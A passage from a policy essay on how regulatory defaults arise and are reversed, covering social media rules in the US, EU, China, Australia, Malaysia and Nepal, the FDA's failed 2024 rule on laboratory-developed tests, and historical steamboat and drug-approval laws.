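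But they were thinking of message boards, web pages and shops. The White House expected online sales to reach tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century, and it wrote about taxes, electronic payments, contracts and copyright. It also assumed that the new market would be widely competitive. Social networks instead favored a few very large companies, because people join the service their friends already use.

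Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006 and later ranked it by predicting what each user would respond to. No legislature had to decide whether a company could do this to hundreds of millions of people without asking, because the rules for message boards already covered it. The default was a choice, but its extension to ranked feeds fits the drift that Collingridge's followers describe.

### The alternatives at the time

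Licensing was a real option in the 1990s. In 1996 Singapore put internet services under a "class license", which covered most websites automatically but required political and religious ones to register. An American version could have started with the big commercial services, which together had almost 12 million subscribers. But it would soon have become unworkable, or a form of censorship, as individuals began publishing their own pages.

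Liability after notice was more practical, and the United States adopted it for copyright in 1998. Services that remove material after a copyright owner complains generally avoid liability for users' infringement. YouTube and Facebook grew under this system. Start-ups such as Hyves in the Netherlands and StudiVZ in Germany attracted millions of users under the EU's version, which also covered libel, so liability after notice doesn't seem to prevent social networks from starting. But the Fourth Circuit was right that it invites unfounded complaints. In a 2016 study of a large sample of automated copyright complaints, Jennifer Urban and colleagues judged nearly a third questionable.

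Age checks were the weakest option in 1997. The Communications Decency Act protected publishers who asked for a credit card or an adult identification number, but the trial court in *Reno* found that most noncommercial sites couldn't afford such checks. In 1998 Congress passed a similar law limited to commercial sites, and the courts blocked that too. Another 1998 law required parental consent before companies collected data from children under 13. Most platforms responded by setting a minimum age of 13 and asking for a date of birth, which a child can make up. Age checks have since become cheaper, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornographic websites.

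### China's license

China chose prior approval for internet services in September 2000, three months after the EU forbade it. Under the State Council's rules, a commercial service needs a license and a noncommercial one must register. The rules ban nine kinds of content, including rumors that disturb social order, and services must remove such material, keep a record of it and report it. Operators had to apply or register separately to run message boards.

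China built a huge social media industry under licensing. WeChat, a messaging and social app, has more than 1.3 billion monthly users. Some of this success came from the government blocking YouTube, Facebook and Twitter in 2009, so it doesn't show that licensing is harmless to innovation. Chinese start-ups were also at risk. Fanfou, an early rival to Twitter, went offline in July 2009 after riots in Xinjiang and did not return until November 2010. By then, the larger company Sina had launched Weibo and taken the market.

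Licensing has severely harmed speech, because a company that can lose its license has a strong incentive to delete too much. In a 2013 study of posts on nearly 1,400 Chinese sites, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors tolerated a good deal of criticism of the government but removed posts that might lead to collective action. Such censorship can also hide dangers. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that the streaming platform YY began blocking phrases about the new virus in Wuhan on December 31, 2019, weeks before most people knew how serious it was.

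Supporters of licensing can fairly reply that a democracy would use different criteria, and that control over companies helps a government act quickly. In September 2021, under official pressure to protect children, Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, limited users under 14 to 40 minutes a day. But a license can serve many purposes, and the authority that issues it decides which harms count. China designed its licensing mainly to prevent political trouble.

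### Duties before launch in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to prior approval than anything in American law. It places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess the risks their services pose to things like children's wellbeing, elections and public health. They must do this at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks, and then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide revenue.

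The first test came in April 2024, when TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and could exchange them for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The Commission feared that the rewards would be addictive, especially for children. It demanded the risk assessment, opened a formal case on April 22, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later. In August it made a binding promise to withdraw the program from the EU permanently.

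TikTok had launched the rewards without asking the Commission, which found out afterwards, so this was not prior approval. But the duty to assess the rewards before launch shifted part of the burden of proof. The Commission could act on TikTok's failure to assess them properly, without having to show that they had hurt anyone. The case took 105 days from its formal opening.

Older features have been much harder to change. In February 2024 the Commission also opened a case about TikTok's main app, partly over addictive design. It took until February 2026 to reach a preliminary finding that features such as endless scrolling and autoplay broke the law. The cases differ in complexity, but Collingridge would have predicted the contrast. A company can easily drop a two-week-old rewards program, but endless scrolling is part of how its business works.

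Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 uses a similar method. Services must assess the risks of illegal content and of harm to children, and reassess them before making any significant change to their design. Since July 2025, services that allow pornography or content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders have had to use effective age checks to keep children from seeing it. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but companies do not need its consent to launch a service. When the age checks began, many people downloaded software that makes them appear to be in another country.

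### Australia's minimum age

Australia's rule took effect on December 10, 2025. Platforms must take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from holding accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty. Each company judges for itself whether the law covers its service, and if the regulator disagrees, a court decides. The rule sets an age limit, but platforms still need no license to operate.

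Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December. There are only about 2.5 million Australians aged 8 to 15, according to Biometric Update's *Australian age assurance law prompts removal of 4.7M underage accounts*. Many children must have had several accounts, and some accounts were probably dormant, so the total is a poor measure of how many children left.

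Survey results are more modest. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the regulator's own evaluation, compares children aged 10 to 15 just before the rule began with a smaller group from the same survey three months later.

| Measure | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who agree that most kids their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
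| Parents unaware that their child had used social media in the past four weeks | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Parents at least somewhat supportive of the rule | 68.6% | 68.1% |

The share of children with accounts fell by about a fifth. Half of those who still had one said the platform had never asked them to confirm their age, and 18 percent said it had estimated their age incorrectly. Most reported little or no change in their wellbeing or offline activities. Many also kept using the platforms, since the law restricts accounts but not viewing. According to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026), 81.5 percent of the children in the later survey had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks.

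A study in the *British Medical Journal* in June found that 85 percent of a group of young Australians still used restricted platforms. Some news reports give the group's ages as 12 to 15 and others as 12 to 17, and the wider range would include some people legally allowed to have accounts.

These results provide more evidence about weak enforcement than about whether keeping children off social media would help them. Fewer children think everyone else is using it, which may matter most in the long run because fear of missing out is one reason they join. The rise in unaware parents is a warning sign that some use may be becoming hidden.

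The government has responded by proposing to double the maximum fine and give the regulator more power to demand evidence from companies, according to Telecompaper's *Australia proposes stronger enforcement and higher penalties for U-16 social media law*. In October 2026 it was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*). In November the High Court heard two challenges to the law, one from the forum company Reddit and one from a rights group, the Digital Freedom Project. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) reports that the group relies on a freedom of political communication implied in Australia's constitution.

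### Lawsuits and new laws in the United States

Section 230 was still in the US Code in September 2026, despite years of bills to repeal it. Its one major amendment, in 2018, removed protection for some claims about sex trafficking. Most of the change to the law has come through the courts.

Plaintiffs have learned to sue over a platform's own conduct. In 2024 a federal appeals court let a mother sue TikTok over the death of her ten-year-old daughter, who had attempted a "blackout challenge" that the app recommended to her. The judges reasoned that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect the company. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child. Her lawyers blamed features such as endless scrolling rather than other users' posts. A day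 earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety.

Even the larger sum is less than Meta earns in a day. But thousands of similar claims were pending, and awards on that scale could change how companies design their products. Roughly two decades after the platforms opened, that would restore some of the after-the-fact liability that Section 230 took away.

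Congress has also adopted, for one kind of content, a form of the notice rule that the Fourth Circuit rejected in Zeran's case. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has given platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image posted without the subject's consent once that person makes a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement.

Several states now require age checks or parental consent before minors can open accounts. Courts have blocked some of these laws and let others take effect while lawsuits continue. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its law for the time being, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

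Congress did make one app's operation depend on government approval. A 2024 law barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, gave up control through a sale that the president found sufficient. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and a new American joint venture took over in January 2026. The law applied because of TikTok's foreign ownership, so an American company with an identical app would not have needed approval.

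### Governments that brought in licenses

Outside China, a few governments have tried to require permission for platforms that people were already using. Since January 2025, Malaysia has required a license for social media and messaging services with at least eight million users in the country. TikTok and WeChat obtained theirs promptly, but X and Google did not apply, and Google argued that the rule did not fit YouTube. In January 2026 the government began treating all services above the threshold as licensed. This gives the regulator clearer authority over them, but they no longer have to wait for approval.

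Nepal tried to enforce registration more strictly. On September 4, 2025, it ordered internet companies to block 26 platforms that had not registered with the government, including Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube. Many Nepalis used them to run small businesses and to talk to relatives working abroad. Young people, already angry about corruption, protested on September 8, and police killed at least 19 people. The government lifted the block that night, and the prime minister resigned the next day.

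## When does a regulator's inaction become the rule? Genetic testing

Malaysia and Nepal tried to require permission for services that people were already using. In 2024 the FDA tried something similar with tests that American medical laboratories design themselves, but it argued that these tests had needed its approval since 1976 and that it had chosen not to enforce the requirement. A federal judge ruled in 2025 that the FDA had never had the power to require approval.

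### Two routes to market

A company with a new genetic test can sell it as a kit to hospitals and other laboratories. Under the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, a kit is a medical device and generally needs FDA review before sale. To get "clearance" for a moderate-risk kit, the maker usually has to show that the kit is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A high-risk kit needs "approval", which requires much more evidence. For a new kind of test with low or moderate risk, the FDA can grant a "De Novo" authorization.

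The company can instead open its own laboratory, design the test there, and have doctors send in blood or saliva. The chemistry and the results may be the same, but this is a laboratory-developed test, and the FDA has generally not required any review of it. In practice, whether the FDA requires review has depended on who makes the test and where they run it.

The FDA did not formally decide on this exemption when the 1976 law took effect. It "developed as a matter of practice", according to the FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests* (2024). Hospital laboratories in the 1970s made tests in small numbers, mostly by hand, and often for patients of doctors at the same institution. Exempting these tests probably did little harm. By 2024 large companies were taking samples from across the country and using software to interpret them. Myriad Genetics, for example, began selling tests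 for inherited breast cancer risk in 1996 without FDA review.

The exemption also put kit makers at a disadvantage. A manufacturer could spend years getting a kit through the FDA, and laboratories could then develop similar tests and sell them without review. The FDA thought this discouraged manufacturers from inventing new tests.

### What the laboratory law checks

Laboratories were still regulated under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), which Congress passed after reports that overworked technicians were misreading Pap smears. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programs, enforces the law. Papagiannopoulos, in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, lists the law's main requirements. A laboratory that develops complex tests needs a director who is a physician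 or holds a relevant doctorate. It must follow quality controls, accept regular inspections, and analyze check samples several times a year to show that its results are correct.

CLIA mainly covers whether a laboratory measures things correctly (analytical validity). It does not require proof that the result means anything for the patient's health (clinical validity). A laboratory must check the accuracy of a test it has designed, but it does not have to send anyone the evidence before it starts testing patients.

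Suppose a laboratory reads one position in a gene correctly every time, and a variant there raises the risk of a disease from 10 in 1,000 to 12 in 1,000. The laboratory can truthfully tell a carrier that her risk is 20 percent higher than other people's, but she has learned almost nothing useful, because 988 of every 1,000 carriers will never get the disease, compared with 990 of every 1,000 other people. By contrast, about 70 percent of women with a harmful variant in the BRCA1 gene develop breast cancer by the age of 80, compared with about 13 percent of women in general over their lifetimes.

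Even an accurate test can also produce mostly false alarms when a condition is rare. A prenatal blood test might, for example, screen for a disorder that affects one pregnancy in 20,000, detect 90 percent of affected pregnancies, and give a false alarm in only one in 2,000 healthy ones. Among a million pregnancies, it would find 45 of the 50 affected ones and wrongly flag about 500 healthy ones, so more than 90 percent of the alarms would be false. A *New York Times* investigation in 2022 found that positive results from several real prenatal tests for rare disorders were usually wrong. Doctors can check a result with another procedure, but some patients had not understood that they needed one.

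### Reversals that failed

In 1992 the FDA circulated a draft policy that claimed authority over laboratories' "home-brew" tests. After laboratories objected, the agency promised not to use that authority routinely. In 1997 it regulated some of the ingredients that laboratories buy for their tests and required laboratories using them to state on their reports that the FDA had not cleared or approved the test.

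Genetic tests then got separate attention because the Human Genome Project was about to produce many more of them. A federal task force, led by the pediatrician Neil Holtzman of Johns Hopkins University, recommended in 1997 that developers submit their evidence to independent reviewers before offering a test. It also asked the health secretary to appoint a permanent advisory committee. In July 2000 that committee recommended that the FDA review all new genetic tests before they were used, including those that laboratories made for their own use. Health Secretary Donna Shalala accepted the recommendation in January 2001, days before leaving office. The Bush administration did not carry it out and let the committee's charter expire in 2002.

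This was probably the best chance for a reversal. In 2000 American laboratories offered genetic tests for only about 300 conditions, and the proposal came from a committee that the government had appointed to study the question. Courts still generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, though the Supreme Court had rejected the FDA's claim of authority over cigarettes only a few months before the committee reported.

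The FDA's next attempt, in 2006, covered only tests that use a formula to combine many measurements into a single score. One such test uses the activity of 70 genes to estimate whether breast cancer will return. A doctor cannot check the score by looking at the measurements, so the FDA had a good reason to start with these tests. It cleared the breast cancer test in 2007 but never finished the policy. Meanwhile, CMS dropped a plan to make genetics a separate specialty under CLIA, which would have allowed specific standards for genetic laboratories.

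In 2014 the FDA proposed to regulate laboratory-developed tests in general, in stages over nine years. In 2016 a House committee told the agency to stop and work with Congress on a new law. In January 2017 the FDA announced that it would give legislators time to find a solution. The health department's lawyers went further in 2020 and questioned whether the FDA had any authority over these tests. The Biden administration took the opposite position the following year.

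Congress came closest to acting in 2022, when a Senate committee added the VALID Act to a larger FDA bill. The act would have regulated test kits and laboratory-developed tests under one new system, but negotiators removed it before the final vote. By then the FDA had spent years waiting for Congress, and laboratories had a growing number of tests to defend.

### 23andMe and the tests that people bought for themselves

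The FDA took a stricter position on tests that consumers ordered without a doctor. It says its exemption never covered them, because it had relied on doctors to choose the right test and explain the result. But for several years it did little to enforce that position.

23andMe, a California company, began selling its test in November 2007 for $999. Customers mailed in saliva and received reports on their ancestry and risk of various diseases. New York and California sent warning letters to such companies in 2008. The FDA stepped in publicly in May 2010, after a rival called Pathway Genomics announced that it would sell collection kits in about 6,000 Walgreens drugstores. Walgreens postponed the sale. In June the FDA sent letters telling 23andMe and four other companies that their products were medical devices that lacked the required clearance or approval.

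23andMe applied for FDA clearance of some of its reports in 2012, but the agency found the applications incomplete and asked for more evidence. The company stopped replying in May 2013 and began a national advertising campaign later that year. By then its test cost $99 and the company had nearly half a million customers.

On November 22, 2013, the FDA ordered 23andMe to stop marketing its test. In its warning letter, the agency gave the example of a false result for BRCA variants, which could lead a woman to have unnecessary surgery or reassure one who was at risk. The FDA did not have to show that this had happened to anyone. 23andMe stopped giving health reports to new customers but went on selling ancestry reports and letting people download their raw data. Customers could upload that data to other websites, which interpreted it for a few dollars or for free, so the order limited 23andMe's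 explanation of the results more than it limited access to them.

In February 2015 the FDA authorized a 23andMe report for the first time, one that told people whether they carried a variant for Bloom syndrome, a rare inherited disorder that they could pass on to their children. The company had shown that the test was accurate and that ordinary people understood the report. The FDA also decided to exempt most similar carrier tests from review before sale. In April 2017 it authorized reports on the risk of ten conditions, including Parkinson's disease and late-onset Alzheimer's. After passing one such review, a company could add similar risk reports without another.

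The FDA did not extend this easier route to tests whose results might lead directly to surgery. It authorized a BRCA report separately in 2018. That report covered only three of more than 1,000 known harmful variants, and those three are most common in people of Ashkenazi Jewish descent, so a negative result did not rule out other harmful variants.

23andMe survived the requirement for prior approval. It did not offer health reports to new customers for almost two years, but by 2018 it had more than five million customers, many of whom mainly wanted to know about their ancestry. Smaller companies might not have survived the interruption, and several of 23andMe's early rivals had already left the market.

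The FDA's review did not cover privacy risks. In 2023 hackers obtained personal information on about 6.9 million 23andMe users, and the company's bankruptcy filing in March 2025 made customers worry about who would buy their genetic data.

The FDA could probably change course because only a few companies were selling these tests and no hospital depended on them. Oddly, as a result, a consumer report on three BRCA variants needed FDA authorization, while a laboratory could examine the whole gene for a surgeon without it.

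### New York reviews tests first

New York State has reviewed laboratory-developed tests since 1991, the year before the FDA's first draft policy. Its rules apply to any laboratory that tests samples from New York, wherever the laboratory is. The New York State Department of Health assigns each test a risk category based on the laboratory's experience with the method, the importance of the test, and the harm that a wrong result could do. The main categories are as follows.

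| Risk | When the laboratory may begin | Does the state review the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| High | After full approval | Yes |
| Moderate | After conditional approval, while the review continues | Yes |
| Low | After approval without a technical review | Usually not |

Unlike CLIA inspectors, New York's reviewers examine clinical validity as well as accuracy. In 1995 the federal government exempted laboratories in New York with state permits from CLIA because the state's requirements were at least as strict, according to a notice in the Federal Register.

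By March 2020 New York had received more than 15,000 applications, including changes to existing tests, according to the New York State Department of Health's *CLEP Releases LDT Review Data*. Of the 2,665 received between 2018 and 2020, 77 percent came from other states, so New York's rules applied to laboratories that served the whole country. But the rules may not always have protected patients elsewhere, because the FDA found that some laboratories may run one version of a test on samples from New York and another on samples from other places.

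New York's experience with advance review weakens the claim that it would shut down genetic testing. Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, developed a test that examines hundreds of genes in a tumor. State and federal reviewers worked together on its evaluation and largely agreed, and the FDA authorized it in 2017. But the state's figures do not show how many laboratories decided not to apply, or how long patients waited. New Yorkers could also benefit from tests that laboratories had first developed and improved in states without such a review. New York is therefore good evidence that prior approval is workable, but weaker evidence about the drawbacks of requiring it nationwide.

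### The 2024 rule

On May 6, 2024, after receiving more than 6,500 comments on its proposal, the FDA issued a final rule to end the general exemption. The legal change was a few words stating that a diagnostic product is a device even when its manufacturer is a laboratory. The FDA planned to phase in enforcement over four years. Laboratories would first have to report harmful errors, then register their tests and meet labeling requirements. Review before sale would begin after three and a half years for high-risk tests and after four for the rest.

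Nobody had a list of the tests involved, because laboratories had never had to register them. The FDA estimated the number from New York, where about a tenth of qualified laboratories made their own tests, with an average of 67 each. Applying those figures to the country gave 1,181 laboratories and 79,114 tests, with about 10,000 new or substantially changed tests a year. The FDA's economic analysis, *Laboratory Developed Tests Final Rule*, gave central annual estimates of $1.29 billion in costs (range $566 million to $3.56 billion) and $3.51 billion in benefits (range $0.99 billion to $11.1 billion).

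The benefits were especially uncertain. For cancer, the FDA multiplied an estimate of deaths from diagnostic error by the chances that the patient had taken a laboratory test, that a laboratory had designed it, that the test was faulty, and that the fault had caused the error. It did not have good data for several of these chances. Its estimate of the share of tested patients whose test a laboratory had designed ranged from 3.9 to 45 percent.

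The FDA also planned to exempt many tests from its review. It would grandfather tests already on sale unless laboratories changed them significantly. The FDA explained that patients relied on these tests and could lose good ones if laboratories could not afford to comply. It would also exempt tests that New York had approved, and tests that a hospital system made for its patients when no authorized product met the need.

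With these exemptions, the FDA expected about 1,460 extra applications a year. It had been receiving about 4,000 applications of the same kinds a year for all medical devices, so the total would have risen by more than a third. New York was already handling almost 900 test applications a year, though its reviews differ from the FDA's. Fees from applicants would have covered only 30 to 40 percent of the FDA's added costs. If Congress had not supplied the rest, new tests could have had to wait for review.

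### How often are laboratory tests wrong?

Both sides of the dispute had evidence that seemed decisive. The FDA pointed out that it had found problems with the design or supporting evidence in 82 of the first 125 requests laboratories sent it for emergency authorization of COVID-19 tests, although the techniques were well understood. In a comparison of cancer tests with a parallel FDA-authorized test, only 7 of 19 laboratories correctly reported every variant. Critics who reanalyzed the data put the number at 8.

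Laboratories answered with the results of the routine check samples. The Association for Molecular Pathology (2026), a professional society, cites several studies showing strong results over a decade or more. One of them, published in *JAMA Oncology* in 2018, compared laboratory-developed tests with FDA-approved ones for mutations in three cancer genes. Both kinds were right more than 97 percent of the time. Most of the laboratories that used FDA-approved kits had modified the procedure, so the difference between the two kinds was less clear in practice than in law.

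These findings are compatible. Check samples tend to contain well-known mutations, and laboratories know the results will be graded. The samples also test only accuracy, not whether a result is useful. The laboratories that submitted the COVID-19 applications were working in a hurry with few patient samples, which may have made the applications worse than normal.

New York's data can also support either side. The state asked for more information at least once on 54 percent of the applications it approved. The FDA took the state's experience as evidence of widespread flaws, but the state eventually approved all of these tests, so the requests could also mean the problems were fixable. In either case, patients elsewhere could have been using the tests before New York's questions were answered.

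Reason objected that some of the FDA's examples were tests that laboratories had submitted for review and that the FDA had then rejected or had the laboratories revise. In its economic analysis, the FDA answered a similar objection by saying that laboratories had kept offering tests after submitting inadequate evidence, and even after their own data showed that the tests did not work. The FDA considered this illegal but had generally chosen not to enforce its rules against laboratories.

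Laboratories' best example of the harm from prior approval also came from the pandemic. The FDA's exemption did not apply in a declared emergency, so in February 2020 laboratories needed authorization for tests they could normally have started using at once. The government's test kits were faulty, and hospital laboratories that could have helped had to wait. On February 29 the FDA let qualified laboratories begin testing before it reviewed their applications. The virus was already spreading undetected by then, though nobody can say how much it would have slowed if testing had started sooner.

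Lawsuits are a weak remedy for wrong results, partly because patients may take years to discover the error. In 2007 a laboratory reported that a South Carolina toddler with seizures had a genetic variant of unknown significance. The boy died in January 2008. His mother sued in 2016, alleging that published research had already linked the variant to a severe form of epilepsy, which his medicines could make worse. In 2018 the state's Supreme Court held that a genetic laboratory counts as a health care provider, so the case faced a six-year limit on malpractice claims.

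The evidence was missing because the exemption meant laboratories did not have to report failures to the FDA, so the FDA could not show how common failures were. When it proposed to change the rule, critics could reasonably complain that it had not measured the problem.

### The March 2025 ruling

The American Clinical Laboratory Association, whose members include Quest Diagnostics and Labcorp, sued within a month of the final rule. Its complaint, ACLA (2024), described laboratory testing as a professional service. The FDA answered that a test consists of instruments, chemicals and other physical parts that work together, and that these parts form a device regardless of who assembles them.

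On March 31, 2025, Judge Sean Jordan of the federal district court for eastern Texas sided with the laboratories and struck down the FDA's rule nationwide. The legal definition of a device lists items such as instruments, machines and implants, and he concluded from it that a device must be a physical product. He reasoned that surgery is not a device even though surgeons use devices such as scalpels. The FDA could still regulate packaged test kits, but not the work of a laboratory, which he considered a service.

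He then turned to CLIA. If the 1976 law already gave the FDA power over laboratories' tests, he wrote, Congress would have had little reason to pass a separate law for laboratories in 1988. This argument was weaker than his first. The FDA had pointed out that CLIA governs how well laboratories perform tests, while device law governs how well manufacturers design them, so neither law makes the other redundant.

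The judge also relied on the long exemption. He observed that, on the FDA's reading, thousands of professionals had been breaking the law for almost fifty years, protected from prosecution only by a policy the FDA could withdraw at any time. He found no sign that the FDA had claimed authority over laboratory testing before 1992, though the agency said it had done so since 1977.

Under American law, an agency does not usually lose a power by leaving it unused. The judge thought Congress had never given the FDA this power in the first place. But the FDA's silence helped the laboratories, because it affected what Congress wrote in 1988. A House report from that year described federal regulation of laboratories as two programs and mentioned no role for the FDA. The Supreme Court had reasoned similarly about later tobacco laws when it rejected the FDA's claim of authority over cigarettes. This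 evidence suggests that an agency's inaction begins to count as the rule once legislators write a new law assuming the agency has no role, which in this case took only twelve years.

By waiting, the FDA also lost the courts' deference. In June 2024, less than two months after the final rule, the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. Courts could still give weight to an interpretation that an agency had adopted early and held consistently, but the FDA's record on laboratories was hard to describe that way. The same rule issued in 2001 might have fared better, although a judge who thought the word "device" clearly excluded laboratory tests would have rejected that too.

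The judge did not decide whether the FDA's evidence was good enough or whether the rule was wise. His ruling leaves open what happens when several companies develop a test together, because he defined the service as something that takes place in one laboratory. Another court could disagree with him, but the government did not appeal, so no higher court considered the question.

### Where the rule stands in late 2026

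On September 19, 2025, the FDA formally restored the old wording, according to *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025) from AABB, an association for blood and cell therapies that had opposed changing it. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025) adjusted the agency's earlier estimates for inflation and counted the costs as savings and the benefits as losses. On those figures, the country would save about $1.4 billion a year and give up about $3.7 billion a year in benefits, although the FDA warned that the ranges overlapped and that it had not measured any effect on innovation.

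Kits still need FDA review, but a test that one laboratory designs and runs for doctors does not, and Congress has not passed the VALID Act or any other replacement. CLIA is now the main federal check on these tests. CMS is reconsidering the CLIA regulations and took public comments on them until September 14, 2026. *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing* (Sundling, 2026), a pathologist's appeal for stronger rules, reports that a professional society expects CMS to propose loosening the CLIA regulations.

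## What has it taken to reverse a default?

In 2025 a court struck down the FDA's attempt to require approval for laboratory tests, but some reversals have succeeded. Congress required steamboat inspections in the nineteenth century and introduced review of new medicines in two steps, in 1938 and 1962. The FDA extended prior approval to e-cigarettes in 2016, when millions of people were already using them. The American government instead loosened its control of encryption, dropping most export licensing between 1996 and 2000.

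### Steamboats

If the water in a steam boiler runs too low to cover the metal above the fire, the metal overheats and weakens until the steam bursts it. On early steamboats the engine's main shaft drove the pumps that fed the boiler, so the pumps stopped whenever the boat did, but the crew usually kept making steam to save time. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi explain in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (1994) that this is why most explosions happened at or near docks.

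Alabama required steamboat inspections in 1826, and five other states followed. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, these laws did almost nothing, because each applied only to travel within one state. Then, on April 25, 1838, all four boilers of the *Moselle* blew up as it left Cincinnati, killing about 150 people. The Senate had already passed a safety bill at President Van Buren's urging. The House then took it up, and it became law ten weeks after the explosion.

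Congress's 1838 law, the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, also applied to boats already in service. Every owner needed a new license by October 1, and had to have the hull inspected once a year and the boilers twice. But the law gave inspectors no test to apply and required only their opinion on whether the boilers were "sound and fit for use". The owner chose when to call an inspector and paid him $5 a visit, which gave inspectors a reason to be lenient. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, and Lindsey (2026), in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, notes that the judges knew little about steamboats, while most people who did were in the business of building them and so could not serve.

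The 1838 law also strengthened liability by requiring courts to treat an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay them. Langlois and colleagues found no sign that the law reduced explosions.

On July 28, 1852, the steamboat *Henry Clay* burned on the Hudson River with about 500 people and two lifeboats aboard, and at least 70 died. Congress passed a much stricter law 33 days later. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Because water barely compresses, a weak boiler would leak or split during the test without exploding. The law also required a locked safety valve that the crew could not tamper with, and it required engineers and pilots to be licensed.

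This law seems to have worked. Explosions on the western rivers had already fallen from about 80 per billion person-miles in 1825 to about 6 in 1851, as builders and crews learned from experience. Langlois and colleagues projected that trend forward and estimated that, without the law, explosions would have averaged about 6 per billion from 1853 to 1860. The actual average was about 2.4. Some of the difference may be due to a new kind of pump that kept working while the boat was docked, which became common shortly before 1852.

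Local officials still enforced the rules unevenly. In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis with more than 2,400 people aboard, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. By the estimate Lindsey uses, more than 1,700 died. The boat was badly overloaded, and its poorly patched boiler violated the 1852 law. In 1871 Congress put inspection under a central federal service with uniform qualifications for inspectors. It also extended licensing to captains and mates, and let inspectors limit the number of passengers.

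### Medicines

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 required sellers to be honest about a medicine's ingredients, but not to test it. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the act did not forbid false claims that a medicine could cure a disease. In 1933 the Roosevelt administration supported a stronger bill, but it stalled in Congress.

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug for infections. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavor, appearance and smell, then shipped it around the country. It killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

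Selling an untested poison as medicine was legal. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to the search for one such medicine and recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. The FDA could seize it only because the label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal basis for acting.

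Congress passed the stalled bill in June 1938, with a new section requiring companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe. This was a notification rule with a 60-day limit. Drugs already on sale were generally exempt unless their makers changed the claims on the label.

The 1962 law also began as a stalled bill, originally aimed at drug prices. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the high price of drugs, some of which hardly worked. Then, in late 1961, doctors abroad linked thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, to thousands of babies born with severely deformed limbs. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to approve it in the United States because the evidence of safety was too thin. But the 1938 law let companies hand out unapproved drugs for testing with almost no supervision. Seidman (1977), in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*,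 reports that about 20,000 Americans had received thalidomide this way. Ten deformed babies were born to women who had taken it early in pregnancy.

The law that Congress passed in October 1962 required supervision of drug trials, which was the obvious lesson of thalidomide. It also required companies to prove that a drug worked, which would have made no difference with thalidomide, and it replaced automatic approval with a positive decision by the FDA. The final law left out Kefauver's price controls. The disaster got the bill passed, but much of its content came from an older argument about whether patients were wasting their money.

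This time Congress included older drugs, telling the FDA to check the effectiveness of those it had cleared only for safety since 1938. About 4,000 were still on sale. The FDA's *Creating a Mandate for Drug Safety, Lacking a Mandate for Drug Efficacy* describes how 30 panels of experts reviewed the companies' evidence between 1966 and 1969. The hearings, new trials and lawsuits that followed took much longer, and the FDA had still not quite finished in 1984. It concluded that about a third of the new drugs it had cleared only for safety were ineffective.

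### Peltzman's estimate of the cost

The best-known criticism of the 1962 law came from the economist Sam Peltzman. From 1951 to 1962, American companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs a year with an active ingredient nobody had sold before. From 1963 to 1970, the average was 16.1.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) tried to work out how much of this fall the law had caused. He assumed that companies develop more drugs when they expect a bigger market, and fitted a model to the years before the law, using prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, about 25 more than actually appeared, and he attributed the whole gap to the law. In Seidman's summary, Peltzman estimated that consumers saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but lost $300–400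 million because they had fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million because there was less competition. The net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drugs.

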